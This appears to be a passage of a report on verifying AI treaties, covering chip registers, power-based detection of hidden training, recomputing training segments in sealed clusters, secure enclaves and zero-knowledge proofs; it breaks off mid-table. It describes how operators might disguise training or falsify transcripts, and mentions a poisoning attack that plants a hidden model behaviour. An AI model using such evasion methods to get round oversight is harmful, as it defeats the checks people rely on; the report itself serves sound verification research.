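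Scher and colleagues wrote this into a draft treaty in November 2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth) would have to be at a declared site. States would register the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so that a company couldn't report good chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

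A chip register shows competitors how fast a company is growing, and it could give an enemy a list of targets. Baker and colleagues still consider it less sensitive than information about how a company uses its chips. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A visit exposes a little more, since an engineer walking between the racks can see how the company connects and cools its chips. Closed cabinet doors would hide most of this, provided inspectors could open some at random and count what was inside.

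Undeclared chips are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and probably 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a very small hidden site matters less unless its owner can link it to others.

Inspectors can also monitor a data centre's connections to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap on every such link. The taps are meant to stop the operator from sending out the results of secret work, which requires that the operator can't hide much information in ordinary traffic. This should work better against a stolen or forbidden model, which is terabytes of data, than against a short research finding. The taps don't prevent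 the secret work itself, or stop the operator from keeping a forbidden model and using it inside the building.

Taps on the cables between chips would reveal much more about the work. They would capture tensors, the blocks of numbers the chips calculate with, which can include a model's weights. According to Baker and colleagues, complete coverage would also require redesigning some of the hardware next to the chips, and the taps would be useless on encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the key.

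Limiting the connections between chips may be better than inspecting the data they carry. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights. For a trillion weights, one full set of corrections is about two terabytes, while a thousand-word answer to a customer is about six kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for instance, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could answer customers but couldn't usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but no code. This would suit only data centres whose owners say they don't train large models, and better ways of training over slow connections would weaken it.

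### Telling training from other work

A data centre that only answers customers' queries also draws a lot of power, so an electricity meter alone can't show that a company is training a model. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published study that gave the false-alarm rate of power-based detection. Earlier programs had recognised training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals, but the operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything. Researchers have since published several tests in which operators tried to disguise their activity.

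The tests rely on how a chip's power use changes with its work. Each step of training ends with an update to the weights, which mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. A model that is only answering questions never updates its weights, so it doesn't cause these dips.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

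They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The table shows how often the program still detected training, first with no examples of disguised training to learn from, and then with examples of the other three disguises.

| Disguise | No examples | Examples of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the weight update into small pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip down | 74–92% | 100% |
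| Mixing real training with decoy inference | 80–100% | at least 99% |
| Training a small set of added weights amid decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

An extra rule that looked for the brief dip in power raised the last figure to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this disguise, so it may not catch others. All four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A cheat would therefore need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours as an open run with full training, and would also have to hide them in the accounts.

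A cheaper method uses the counters already built into the chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this method on 93 training jobs (59 of them disguised), 40 inference jobs and 19 non-AI jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp report that average accuracy was 98.2% across 20 kinds of disguise but only 42.6% for the hardest. Even with better software for classifying the readings, the operator could replay the record of an innocent job while running a forbidden one, because the operator controls the software that reads the counters.

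Both methods need examples of training, and a clever operator will invent a kind that isn't among them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this problem by teaching a program only what permitted work looks like, so that it flags anything else. With 23.4 hours of recordings, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training under five disguises. It also caught all 188 episodes in which the operator alternated training with declared inference, typically within three seconds.

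It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. They could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off alarms on hundreds of chips at once, but a harmless change to the software on every chip might do the same. Kimpson also found that incomplete or corrupt recordings of the permitted work can undermine the method. Inspectors would also depend on the operator to describe that work honestly.

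Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind in a working data centre with thousands of chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) searches a whole building's power draw for the regular rhythm of training steps, but it uses simulated data. A single meter would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship up to 2 million H100s in 2024, and suggest one sensor per rack if inspectors can accept larger errors.

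A power probe can reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered the architecture of neural networks, and even weights, from physical signals like these. A host should therefore treat the raw recording as confidential. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their program worked almost as well with 1/256 of the measurements, so the inspectorate could use a much slower sensor. The slower signal might still reveal something about the architecture, though, and nobody seems to have tested how much. The inspectorate could also put the sensor behind an information barrier that reports only "training" or "not training".

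### Who receives the findings

The same finding can be harmless or damaging depending on who sees it. Baker et al. and Scher et al. would both require developers to submit a great deal of information, but they disagree about which findings should be released.

In the plan from Baker and colleagues, declarations would include weights, training data and code. These would go into computers that both sides had secured, and little would leave those computers except the results of the compliance checks. Other governments would learn whether a developer had kept the rules, but not how it builds its models.

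The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people see much more information. A state would have to tell an inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, about any training run above 10²² operations, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week. The inspectorate's staff could examine all the training code and data, and could ask for copies of the model during and after training. Inspectors representing the United States and China would be at the site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The Technical Body would also share information about declared runs with the two governments "to support independent verification efforts".

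The draft would partly protect the data by supervising access and logging who looked at what. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of the building, but they could remember a short recipe. The article on training also sets no limit on what the Technical Body may pass to Washington and Beijing, and doesn't specify whether this could include code or weights.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries a risk of leaks. They expect the two governments to distrust each other too much to rely on an international body's word, so each must be able to check for itself. Large training runs could use only techniques from an approved list, which should leave few new methods to steal. But the list wouldn't protect model weights. The reporting duty also covers further training of existing models, so a company that used more than 10²² operations to improve its best model might have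 to hand over a copy. A French developer would have a particular reason to object, since the information would go to the governments of its largest competitors.

A bare pass or fail reveals too little. A state that fails will demand to know why, and a rival of a state that passes will want to know how the inspectorate can be sure. For unclear cases, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and only then more intrusive checks on a narrow point. The host would reveal details only when there was a specific doubt, much as in managed access. But somebody has to decide when a doubt is serious enough to justify the next step, and a rival government that wants to see the details has a reason to keep raising doubts.

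## Recomputing parts of a training run in a sealed cluster

A developer who trained a model on forbidden data could declare a harmless data set instead. Power sensors can show inspectors that he trained something, but not what data he used. The inspectors could check his declaration by retraining the model from it and comparing the weights, but that would cost as much as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

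Recomputation does the same check with less computing. Once the developer can no longer change its records, inspectors pick a few short stretches of the run at random and repeat them in a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have checked and sealed. The inspectors learn whether the results agree, but don't see the weights, data or code.

### The procedure step by step

Shavit (2023) describes such a procedure in detail in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, and most of the steps below come from his design.

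Before training starts, the developer fixes the settings and the order of the training data, and gives the inspectors a commitment to both. To make a commitment, a program turns a file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, changing one letter produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The inspectors see only the hashes, but an inspector could still check whether the developer used a particular public book by hashing the book and looking for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each file before hashing it.

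During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the weights plus anything else needed to resume from that moment. The developer keeps the checkpoints in its own data centre and sends the inspectors a hash of each. The inspectors can tell from the hashes that a run is under way, but they learn nothing about the model.

When the run ends, the developer declares the run's code, data and settings by stating which hashes belong to it, but keeps the files themselves. These files and the checkpoints form the training transcript, a full record of how the model was made. The developer may also have to tell the inspectors how far the weights moved between checkpoints, so they can investigate any unusual jump. This disclosure reveals a little about how the training went.

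The inspectors now pick some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next. The developer learns which ones they picked, but if it altered those files, their hashes would no longer match the ones the inspectors already hold.

He then loads the files for these segments into the trusted cluster, and the inspectors load their hashes. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes. It starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of a segment, trains on the declared data with the declared code, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. The cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage, so the inspectors can't read or copy the files.

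Both sides see the output, which is only "match" or "mismatch". If everything matches, the cluster can then check whether the training run followed the rule. It might add up the operations, search the data for banned items or run safety tests on the final weights, and again report only the agreed answers. Scher and Thiergart think partial rerunning can verify practically every property of a training run, because the transcript contains everything that went into the run. A mismatch leads to an investigation, and the developer may then have to reveal more.

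### From ownership disputes to treaties

The idea began as *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a way to prove who had trained a model. Somebody who steals a finished model gets the final weights but not the checkpoints that led to them, and Jia and colleagues argued that faking those checkpoints would take at least as much computation as honest training. They also wanted to help owners who train models on rented computers and can't see whether the work gets done.

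*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers soon showed that false transcripts could pass some of the early schemes and took little compute to make. Detecting false transcripts is even harder under a treaty. Someone who steals a model wants to save money, but Shavit points out that a government might pay twice the cost of a training run to hide what it did. The government also has the true transcript to work from, which a thief lacks.

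Choi and colleagues looked for checks that need little enough computation to run on every segment. They found that a language model does noticeably better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and that this advantage then fades. Inspectors can therefore test each checkpoint on a sample of the data that the developer claims to have just used. If the advantage is missing, the data or the checkpoint is probably false. With a 1% sample of the data, these tests would take about 1.3% as much computation as the training itself.

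The test can't find data that the developer left out of the declaration, because inspectors don't know what to look for, but rerunning the segment can expose the omission. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to a segment of ordinary text, and the rerun ended measurably far from the reported checkpoint. Their main experiments used a model with only 124 million weights, although the memory effect was clearer in a model with a billion. They also assumed that inspectors would see all the files and keep them secret, and suggested a trusted cluster as future work.

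In 2026, researchers tested two recomputation systems on more recent models. Both are for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model (train a finished model further for a particular purpose). Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) built *OVIG*, in which a committee reruns random parts of the work after the provider has committed to it. On a Qwen3 model, checking added 14.3% to the computation. The system caught every kind of cheating they tried, such as skipping data or using less precise arithmetic, but it doesn't keep the data private during a dispute.

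*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer check a provider's fine-tuning without seeing the model's weights. AFTUNE divides fine-tuning into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) over a few training steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later picks blocks to check, and a protected area of the provider's processor recalculates them and reports only the result of the check. The customer relies on the processor's signed statement of what software it ran.

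The recording made fine-tuning 11% to 28% slower for a model with 14 billion weights, and 18% to 36% slower for one with 8 billion. Checking a block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. For the larger model, the provider also had to store at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, which would be about 87 terabytes for a million.

### How many segments to check

Suppose that 5% of a run's segments are false. Each random check has a 95% chance of missing them, so the probability that 60 checks all miss is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, 60 checks have about a 6% chance (1 − 0.999⁶⁰) of catching one, and the inspectors need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

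For a long run, the number of checks needed depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the total number of segments. The computing each check requires depends on the length of the segments. For example, a model with a trillion weights, trained on 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days, has checkpoints of about 14 terabytes, because common training methods store each weight along with a more precise copy and two running averages. Just holding a checkpoint in memory takes 175 H100s, so the trusted cluster in this example has 256.

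| Number of segments | Time between checkpoints | Storage | Time for 60 checks | Time for 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 minutes | 140,000 terabytes | 21 days | 2.9 years |
| 100,000 | 78 seconds | 1.4 million terabytes | 2 days | 105 days |

These times assume that the cluster's chips work as efficiently as the developer's. For the shorter list, inspectors need somewhat fewer than 3,000 checks if they never check the same segment twice. Looking for small violations in a run of this size would still occupy the cluster for months or years, or require an enormous archive.

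Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer save storage by keeping only widely spaced checkpoints. When the inspectors pick a long segment, the developer would retrain it on its own chips and save more checkpoints along the way. The inspectors would then choose a shorter segment between those checkpoints. Jin and colleagues' small blocks save memory instead, because the protected processor never has to hold the whole model.

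Sixty checks are probably enough to enforce a limit on computation, because a developer who hides a worthwhile amount of training behind a false declaration will usually have to falsify a large share of the segments. A ban on certain data is much harder to enforce this way. The run in the example would use about 5 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 5 billion tokens, or tens of thousands of books. A few dozen documents on making a virus more dangerous would fit in a single segment.

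Inspectors are more likely to catch tampering if they choose which blocks to check. Jin and colleagues considered a published attack that used 1,401 poisoned training examples to give a model a hidden behaviour. In their system, those examples would affect at least 22 of the blocks where data enter the model, so checking 10% of those blocks would catch the attack about 90% of the time. But if the provider changes a tenth of the weights at a single step, the change may fall within one block. Inspectors who checked half of all the blocks would then have only a 50% chance of finding it.

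Shavit adds that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The developer would then have to commit to its transcript without knowing what the inspectors would look for. But the host would still have to approve any program that runs on its files, so a test could stay secret only until the inspectors used it.

Jin and colleagues prefer to start checking only after the provider has submitted all its commitments, because early checks could show the provider where the customer tends to look. But under a treaty, waiting would let a developer finish a forbidden model before anyone checked how it was made. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight sets of proposals for AI agreements, accordingly lists audits of declared runs as a way to catch false declarations after the fact. Inspectors who want an earlier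 warning could check segments during the run, choosing them uniformly at random so that the developer has no pattern to exploit.

### Small differences between honest runs

Two honest runs with the same code and data don't end with exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. The resulting differences are tiny at each step but grow as training continues.

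The test for a match therefore has to allow small differences between the recomputed and the declared weights. In the test that Choi and colleagues use, the cluster divides the distance between the two by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the two results are 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. The limit on this error has to be loose enough for honest developers to pass, but loosening it also makes cheating easier. Longer segments need a looser limit because the differences have more time to grow.

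Su and colleagues set the limit by running the same honest training on a varied set of ten AI chips and recording how much the results differed. They compared gradients, the corrections that each training step calculates for the weights, rather than the weights themselves, because later processing can hide a deviation by the time it reaches the weights. The system wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results when they kept the training settings fixed. When they reused a limit with different data, chips or settings, it wrongly rejected 0.055% on average and 1.1% in the worst case.

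Even a low error rate matters when a state could be accused of breaking a treaty. If the system wrongly rejected 0.5% of honest segments, 60 checks would produce at least one false mismatch 26% of the time. At an error rate of 0.055%, that chance falls to about 3%, but 3,000 checks would still produce one or two false mismatches. Inspectors should rerun a mismatched segment, preferably on other chips, before they ask the developer to explain it. They also need a rule for lost checkpoints, because disks fail and an honest developer may not be able to produce every file.

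A cheat who knows the limit can try to stay just inside it. Su and colleagues tested such an attacker, and no attempt succeeded against their system, although each of three earlier methods failed in at least one setting. Jin and colleagues found that tampering with weights during training had the intended effect only when the changes were far larger than ordinary rounding differences. When they checked a model's answers, however, the rounding differences in common 16-bit arithmetic were large enough to hide tampering, so they recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic for checking answers. This would make it harder for inspectors to confirm that a company is serving the same model it submitted for safety tests, because 32-bit arithmetic is slower and companies generally avoid it.

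Developers could also make their chips do every calculation in a fixed order, so that rerunning an honestly reported computation gives exactly the same result. Inspectors would then not need to allow for any difference between the two results. But Su and colleagues found that a method of this kind added nearly five times as much computation as their own method. Developers would also have to change how they train.

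### Reinforcement learning with live tools

Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training in which the model works on tasks and its attempts become the training data. During an attempt, the model may search the web, run programs or talk to another model. The developer can't commit to that data before training because it doesn't exist yet. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend early commitments to this kind of training, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it.

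The developer could instead record every attempt, including what each tool sent back, and commit to the records during training. The cluster could then recompute how these attempts changed the weights and check whether the model, at that checkpoint, was likely to have written the output attributed to it. Having the model try the task again wouldn't work well, because a tiny numerical difference can change one word, and the rest of the attempt may then differ too. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control such differences in a model's output.

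The tools' replies are harder to check. If a tool only runs code, the cluster can run that code again. But a sealed cluster can't repeat a web search, and a page may have changed since the model read it. A dishonest developer could therefore invent replies to make a false transcript look right. A device that records traffic as it enters the data centre could show that a reply came from outside, but it couldn't show that the site sending it was independent of the developer.

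This gap matters more as developers put more of their computation into reinforcement learning. For now, recomputation would work best on the earlier stage of training, when a model learns from a fixed collection of text.

### Whether the declared run was the only one

Even if every segment matches, the inspectors know only that the declared run would produce the declared weights. The developer might have found a harmless data set that leads to the same weights as the forbidden one he used. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues propose using the hash of the data set to generate both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single document would change both, so the developer couldn't gradually adjust a harmless data set until it produced the same weights. The researchers think this makes a second valid transcript extremely hard to find, but they haven't proved it.

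Shavit would similarly require each run to begin from weights that a known program generates from a short number. Otherwise a developer could declare one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended, and stay below a limit on computation. This rule is awkward for the many companies that build new models on old ones. The inspectors would also need the old model's transcript, and a company that trained the model before the agreement may not have kept one.

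The developer could also have secretly trained another model. Recomputation can't reveal this, so inspectors would still have to account for all the developer's chips. In Shavit's full plan, the chips record hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the developer has to produce a transcript that explains each hash. The network taps in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would also record traffic for inspectors to compare later with the declared work.

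The trusted cluster can help with the accounting by timing each segment, which would expose a developer who overstates how long the declared work took. But the developer could submit deliberately slow code that gives the same numerical results as the fast code used in training, and the measured times would then match the overstated ones.

### What the seals have to guarantee

If the cluster works as intended, the developer's secrets never leave it. The inspectors learn that a run took place, roughly when, and whether it followed the rules. But each check brings the full weights and the training code together in one machine, unless the inspectors work with smaller blocks. The developer also has to keep years of checkpoints it might otherwise have deleted, which gives thieves more to steal from its data centre.

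Both the inspector and the inspected party must be able to trust the cluster, as with a warhead detector. A simple 1970s processor can solve this problem for a detector but not for the cluster, because training a large model takes modern chips. Shavit suggests that a neutral third party could run the cluster, or that both sides could oversee it together.

The developer's worry about leaks is the easier one to address. A chip with a hidden function can't send out the weights if the cluster has no network connection, sits in a shielded room and never leaves the site. After the check, the two sides can cut the power to clear the memory and destroy any part that might still hold data. The developer must also make sure nobody can send signals out through the power supply or the timing of the answers.

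It is harder to convince the inspectors that a "match" is genuine, especially if the developer's country designed the chips. The inspectors could rerun some segments on chips from another maker, which would make a hidden function in one design much less useful. They could also include segments they know to be false and check whether the cluster reports a mismatch. But some companies train on chips of their own design. Choi and colleagues warn that inspectors may be unable to obtain matching hardware, and that if the developer supplies it, the inspectors have to trust the developer again.

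The published tests don't show whether two rival governments would trust such a cluster. Jin and colleagues assume that the customer trusts the protected processor, and Su and colleagues assume that most of their committee is honest. Baker and colleagues list building trusted clusters and detecting deceptive code and data among the unsolved problems. Ansari also rates this kind of proof as needing further research and development. Only three of the eight sets of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include rerunning declared work.

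Companies could start practising without a treaty. Shavit proposed in 2023 that they publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs and help one another check them. A company doing this couldn't prove that it had no other runs, but it would learn what the storage costs and how often its own honest reruns fail to match. Neutral clusters would also be useful before a treaty, because outside auditors could test a company's models there without being able to take the weights.

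## Proofs supplied by chips and by cryptography

A developer could supply evidence from the original computation instead of having parts of a run recomputed. A chip can sign a statement about the software it is running, a method called attestation, or the developer can produce a mathematical proof that a calculation was correct. Attestation takes little extra computing, but the inspector has to trust whoever made the chip. A mathematical proof removes most of the need for that trust, but for a large model it still takes roughly a hundred times as much computing as the calculation itself, and often far more.

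### How attestation works

Attestation relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how one works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

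Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. A technician who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Engineers call this confidential computing because the data stay encrypted in memory while the computer is using them, whereas ordinary encryption protects data only in storage or in transit.

As the enclave loads its software, it hashes each layer, from the basic firmware to the final program. The chip signs these hashes, called the "measurement", together with a random number that the inspector has just sent, so the host can't pass off an old report as a new one. The inspector then compares the hashes with those of the software she approved. She also needs to know what that software does, so ideally its code is public and anyone can compile it into exactly the same file.

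Suppose a rule requires every model to pass a safety test, and a developer has given the inspectorate a commitment to the model's weights. The two sides agree on a program that loads the weights, checks them against the commitment, runs the test and reports only the score and whether the weights match. Nobody can log in to the enclave, and the program has no other way to send data out. Once both sides have checked the signed measurement, the developer sends the weights and the inspector sends her questions, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. If the enclave reports a match and a score of 93%, the inspector knows that the approved test ran on the committed model, although she never saw the model and the developer never saw her questions.

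Bicakci (2026) stresses in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that attestation can show that the right program processed the right input, but not that the program's judgement was sound.

### The Gemini pilot

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, describes a small trial of this idea in 2024 with the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public data set, so neither side risked revealing a secret.

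In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced a test with real secrets on both sides. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, and ran it on a single Nvidia H100 in its own cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, supplied questions from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content.

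The pilot showed that the procedure works with a commercial model, but nobody published a score, so the public learned nothing about how safe the model is. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test, and it gave Google a confidential report.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, citing Nvidia's measurements. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle. The US standards institute NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and hopes to base voluntary standards on them, which might reduce the legal and review work.

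The code was hard to review because it can also be secret. The intended solution lets each side black out sensitive parts of its program, while the software checks that the hidden parts call only approved mathematical functions, none of which can send data out. Gemini's code also used Google's own unpublished functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect everything, but it accepted the arrangement.

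AVERI had to rely on Google in two other ways. Nobody outside Google could rebuild some of the system software and confirm that it matched the published code, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. The evidence that Google couldn't see the questions therefore came partly from Google. Trask and colleagues don't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google uses to serve its customers. An inspectorate would need that check, because otherwise a company could submit a safer model.

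Larger models will need more chips. A trillion weights at two bytes each would fill the memory of at least 25 H100s, and the connections between the chips would have to be encrypted as well. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

Inspectors may also want to do more than question a model. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would let auditors record a model's internal activity and alter it during a test, while the weights stay in the enclave. These recordings contain much more data than a score, so the design also limits and monitors what the auditors take out.

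### Whom the inspector has to trust

An inspector who relies on attestation has to trust the chip maker. Anyone who holds the maker's signing keys could certify a fake enclave, and outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers of the chip's software because the maker keeps them secret. She also has to trust whoever runs the service that verifies the reports, unless she verifies them herself. Somebody also has to read the approved program closely enough to notice any flaws, because the chip will sign a flawed program too.

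Trask and colleagues argue that cheating would usually require the cloud provider and the chip maker to work together. That is fairly reassuring to a company, which can assume that neither would risk its business to steal a set of test questions. It is much less reassuring to a rival government such as China's, because Google, Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American and China could reasonably fear that the US government would order them to cooperate. China might then doubt an attestation from an American data centre when it is the inspector, or fear that an American chip would leak its model's weights when it is the host.

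The host also has physical access to the machine. Researchers with such access have broken several commercial enclaves, and *Attestable Audits* (2025) cites some of the published attacks. Manufacturers have addressed some of these with software updates, and an inspector can refuse any enclave whose measurement shows an outdated version. For attacks that need access to the memory hardware, Intel and AMD have generally replied that their products don't claim to resist them. That may satisfy a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards, but it is little use to an inspector, because the guards work for the host. She would want the enclave in a sealed and watched room, which would still take much of the work of building a trusted cluster.

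### A sealed processor beside the chip

Some researchers want to replace commercial security features with hardware designed for use between rivals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, with an enclosure around it to prevent tampering. The processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules and report only whether the chip had complied. Baker and colleagues group this design with network taps because it can also work by monitoring the data passing between chips.

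The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeds an agreed limit. This would be much stronger than reporting a violation afterwards, but a rival who controlled the processor could switch off a country's AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Parts of such a device already exist. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for security hardware, and seL4 is a small, open operating-system core built for high security. Commercial chips also have some protection against tampering. But nobody has built a complete device that rival governments accept. Aarne and Petrie think the processor's logic could be checked fairly well after the design is finished. They are less confident about the enclosure, because engineers have no comparable way to prove that a physical barrier will hold.

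Aarne and Petrie doubt that governments would accept existing commercial chip designs. Chipmakers rush their products to market and usually plan for weaker attackers than a state. Even an open design might contain a deliberate weakness that reviewers miss. They mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards in this way.

Rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to one another. If they can't cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Each side could also build one of two nested enclosures. A hidden weakness in one side's parts would then be of little use by itself.

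The two sides would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one finished device in a thousand in great detail. If a cheat slips in 1,000 doctored devices, this sample has a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but if the cheat slips in just one, the chance is 0.1%. That may be acceptable for a limit on training, which a cheat can't break with one chip, but Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to steal a model. Sampling is therefore better at enforcing the treaty than at protecting the companies' weights. Baker and colleagues add that countries may have to replace insecure chips already in use, or attach monitoring devices to them.

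### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof avoids most of these arguments about hardware. The inspector can check it on her own computer, no matter who made the developer's chips. The protocol for comparing nuclear warheads applies the same idea to physical objects.

Suppose a model consists of one artificial neuron with two secret weights, 4 and −1. The developer has committed to these weights. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. For inputs of 2 and 3, the total is 2 × 4 + 3 × (−1) = 5. The developer wants to prove that the committed weights give 5 without revealing the weights.

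He picks two random numbers to mask the weights, here 17 and 40. He commits to these as well and announces 2 × 17 + 3 × 40 = 154. The inspector then picks a random number, here 6. He multiplies each weight by 6, adds its mask, and sends her the results, 41 and 34.

| | First number | Second number | 2 × first + 3 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (secret) | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Masks (secret) | 17 | 40 | 154 |
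| Masks plus 6 × weights (sent) | 41 | 34 | 184 |

The inspector checks that 2 × 41 + 3 × 34 equals 154 + 6 × 5, and both are 184. If the prover had claimed an output of 7 instead of 5, the second sum would be 196 and the proof would fail. He could pass the check with a false output only by guessing the inspector's number, 6, before he announced the 154. In practice she would pick her number from a range far too large for him to guess it.

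She also has to know that he used the committed weights. Ordinary hashes can't show this, but with some other commitments she can add them together without opening them, and so confirm that 41 is the committed mask plus six times the committed weight. She still can't work out the weight, because 41 could be 17 + 6 × 4 or 11 + 6 × 5. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a huge number, like the hours on a clock, so that every possible weight is equally likely.

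The inspector learns the output, because it is part of the statement. With a second output for different inputs, the inspector could usually calculate both weights in this tiny model. The developer can reveal less by proving a narrower statement, such as "the model scored above 90% on this test".

A language model repeats this kind of sum billions of times, with other steps in between. Some of those steps, such as replacing negative totals with zero, aren't simple sums. Many systems handle them by proving that each input and its result appear together in a public table of correct pairs. These steps can take up most of the proving time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system tested on models of up to 13 billion weights. For four models with 1 to 2 billion weights, one function that turns scores into proportions took 56% to 64% of the proving time.

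A cryptographic proof has two limits that matter for inspections. The developer has to run the calculation to prove it, so he sees the test questions, which an enclave could have hidden from him. The proof also covers only one exact calculation, and many proof systems replace the model's arithmetic with a simpler version. The proof then applies to that version, which may occasionally give a different answer from the model customers use.

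### What inference proofs cost

A 2025 estimate put the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof at about 500,000 times the original computation. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking models' answers, cites a result in which a general-purpose system took 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. An H100 can produce such a token in about five milliseconds, which implies roughly the same overhead.

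Newer measurements are much lower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) ran zkLLM, a specialised system from 2024, on a model of the same size. The proof for 2,048 tokens took an average of 48 seconds over only two runs, 249 times as long as running the model normally on the same machine. This figure isn't exactly comparable with the older one, because processing a long passage in one go is much more efficient than producing one token at a time.

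*Sable* (2026) reports that proving takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per token for a model with 32 billion weights. Running the model normally takes about two operations per weight per token, or 0.005 trillionths of a second at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so proving takes roughly 100 to 150 times as long. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, but it cites a similar figure for FlashProve, a system that does, when proving a model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

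The table shows how long proofs take for models of different sizes. The two smallest are versions of GPT-2, which *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested on ordinary processors. The others ran on AI chips.

| Weights | Text covered | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
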